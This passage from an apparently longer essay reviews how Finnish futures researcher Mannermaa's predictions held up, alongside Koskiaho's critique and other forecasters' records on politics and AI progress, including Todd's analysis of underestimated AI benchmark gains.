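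Koskiaho also finds that Mannermaa slightly underrated market liberalism. He had treated the neo-liberal information society and the Nordic welfare state as separate paths, but by 2020 market thinking had spread deep into the welfare state itself, apparently driven by the European Union. Her example is publicly funded social and health care run by private firms. Market liberals assume that customers can look after their own interests, but the heaviest users of these services are often old or disabled people who cannot. Mannermaa had seen one form of this danger. In one of his scenarios, global companies win and people quickly forget the Nordic welfare society. But he imagined this as a different world rather than a gradual change within the existing one.

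Koskiaho is unfair to Mannermaa when she writes that the report seems to start from Francis Fukuyama's idea that liberal democracy had won the battle of ideologies. Mannermaa rejects that idea by name as an over-simplification and warns that nobody can take the worldwide success of democracy for granted. He suggests, as a joke, that the winning ideology might be that running the world is "the stuff of heroes". Koskiaho sees something like this in the prominence of the American and Chinese leaders of 2020.

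Mannermaa's worst political prediction was that parties with "a mandate of xenophobia" would be weak and very short-lived. He also thought the Finnish party map would hardly change by 2017. But the nationalist Finns Party's share of the vote rose from 4 percent in 2007 to 19 percent in 2011, and the party joined the government after winning 20 percent in 2023.

Koskiaho dated her article 28 February 2020. Within a few weeks the coronavirus had changed the situation drastically, and she added a postscript admitting that futures researchers find it hard to allow for sudden crises because they rely on long trends.

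### Beside other forecasters

Forecasters who publish their results are often wrong, even over short periods. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, has graded 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Nobody can calculate a fair percentage for Mannermaa, because he rarely gave a number or a date and the result would depend on which predictions were chosen.

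Todd scored forecasts about AI over eighteen months and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The public and the "superforecasters", people with the best records in predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they promised in six months took six to eighteen. Todd includes his own failures, such as his August 2025 prediction that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

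Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he had often placed his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misread AI scores, which tend to multiply at each step rather than rise by a fixed amount. Going from 2% to 4% is therefore as large an advance as going from 10% to 20%, and a forecaster who expects only another two points will guess too low.

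Some forecasts were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The respondents were also close on several other tests. They missed badly only on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. People can evidently forecast results on a known test fairly well a year ahead, but they did far worse at predicting when AI would first solve a famous open problem. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median guess was that AI would not solve something like a Millennium problem until about 2054.

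Against that figure, Stedron's forecast of computers steering research in the 2020s looks remarkable. But he also predicted internet implants by 2020, and a forecaster who expects everything early will be right about whatever does come early. Sceptics expected too little. MTV Uutiset reviewed a 2017 book by the Finnish engineer Pentti Haikonen, who saw no prospect of general artificial intelligence or machine consciousness. He described AI as a collection of skilfully written algorithms that do what their programmers have told them. This description has aged badly, because AI has since solved problems that no mathematician could solve, and no programmer told it how. Those mathematical results don't settle whether he was right to doubt machine consciousness.

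Mannermaa guessed that his report would seem too cautious after fifty years. That period ends in 2056, but his predictions about machine intelligence have already proved too cautious. He allowed a century for a contest that began within two decades, and he expected politicians to have computer advisers sometime after 2017 but did not foresee that anyone with a telephone would have one. His predictions about voting, marriage and world government were too bold.
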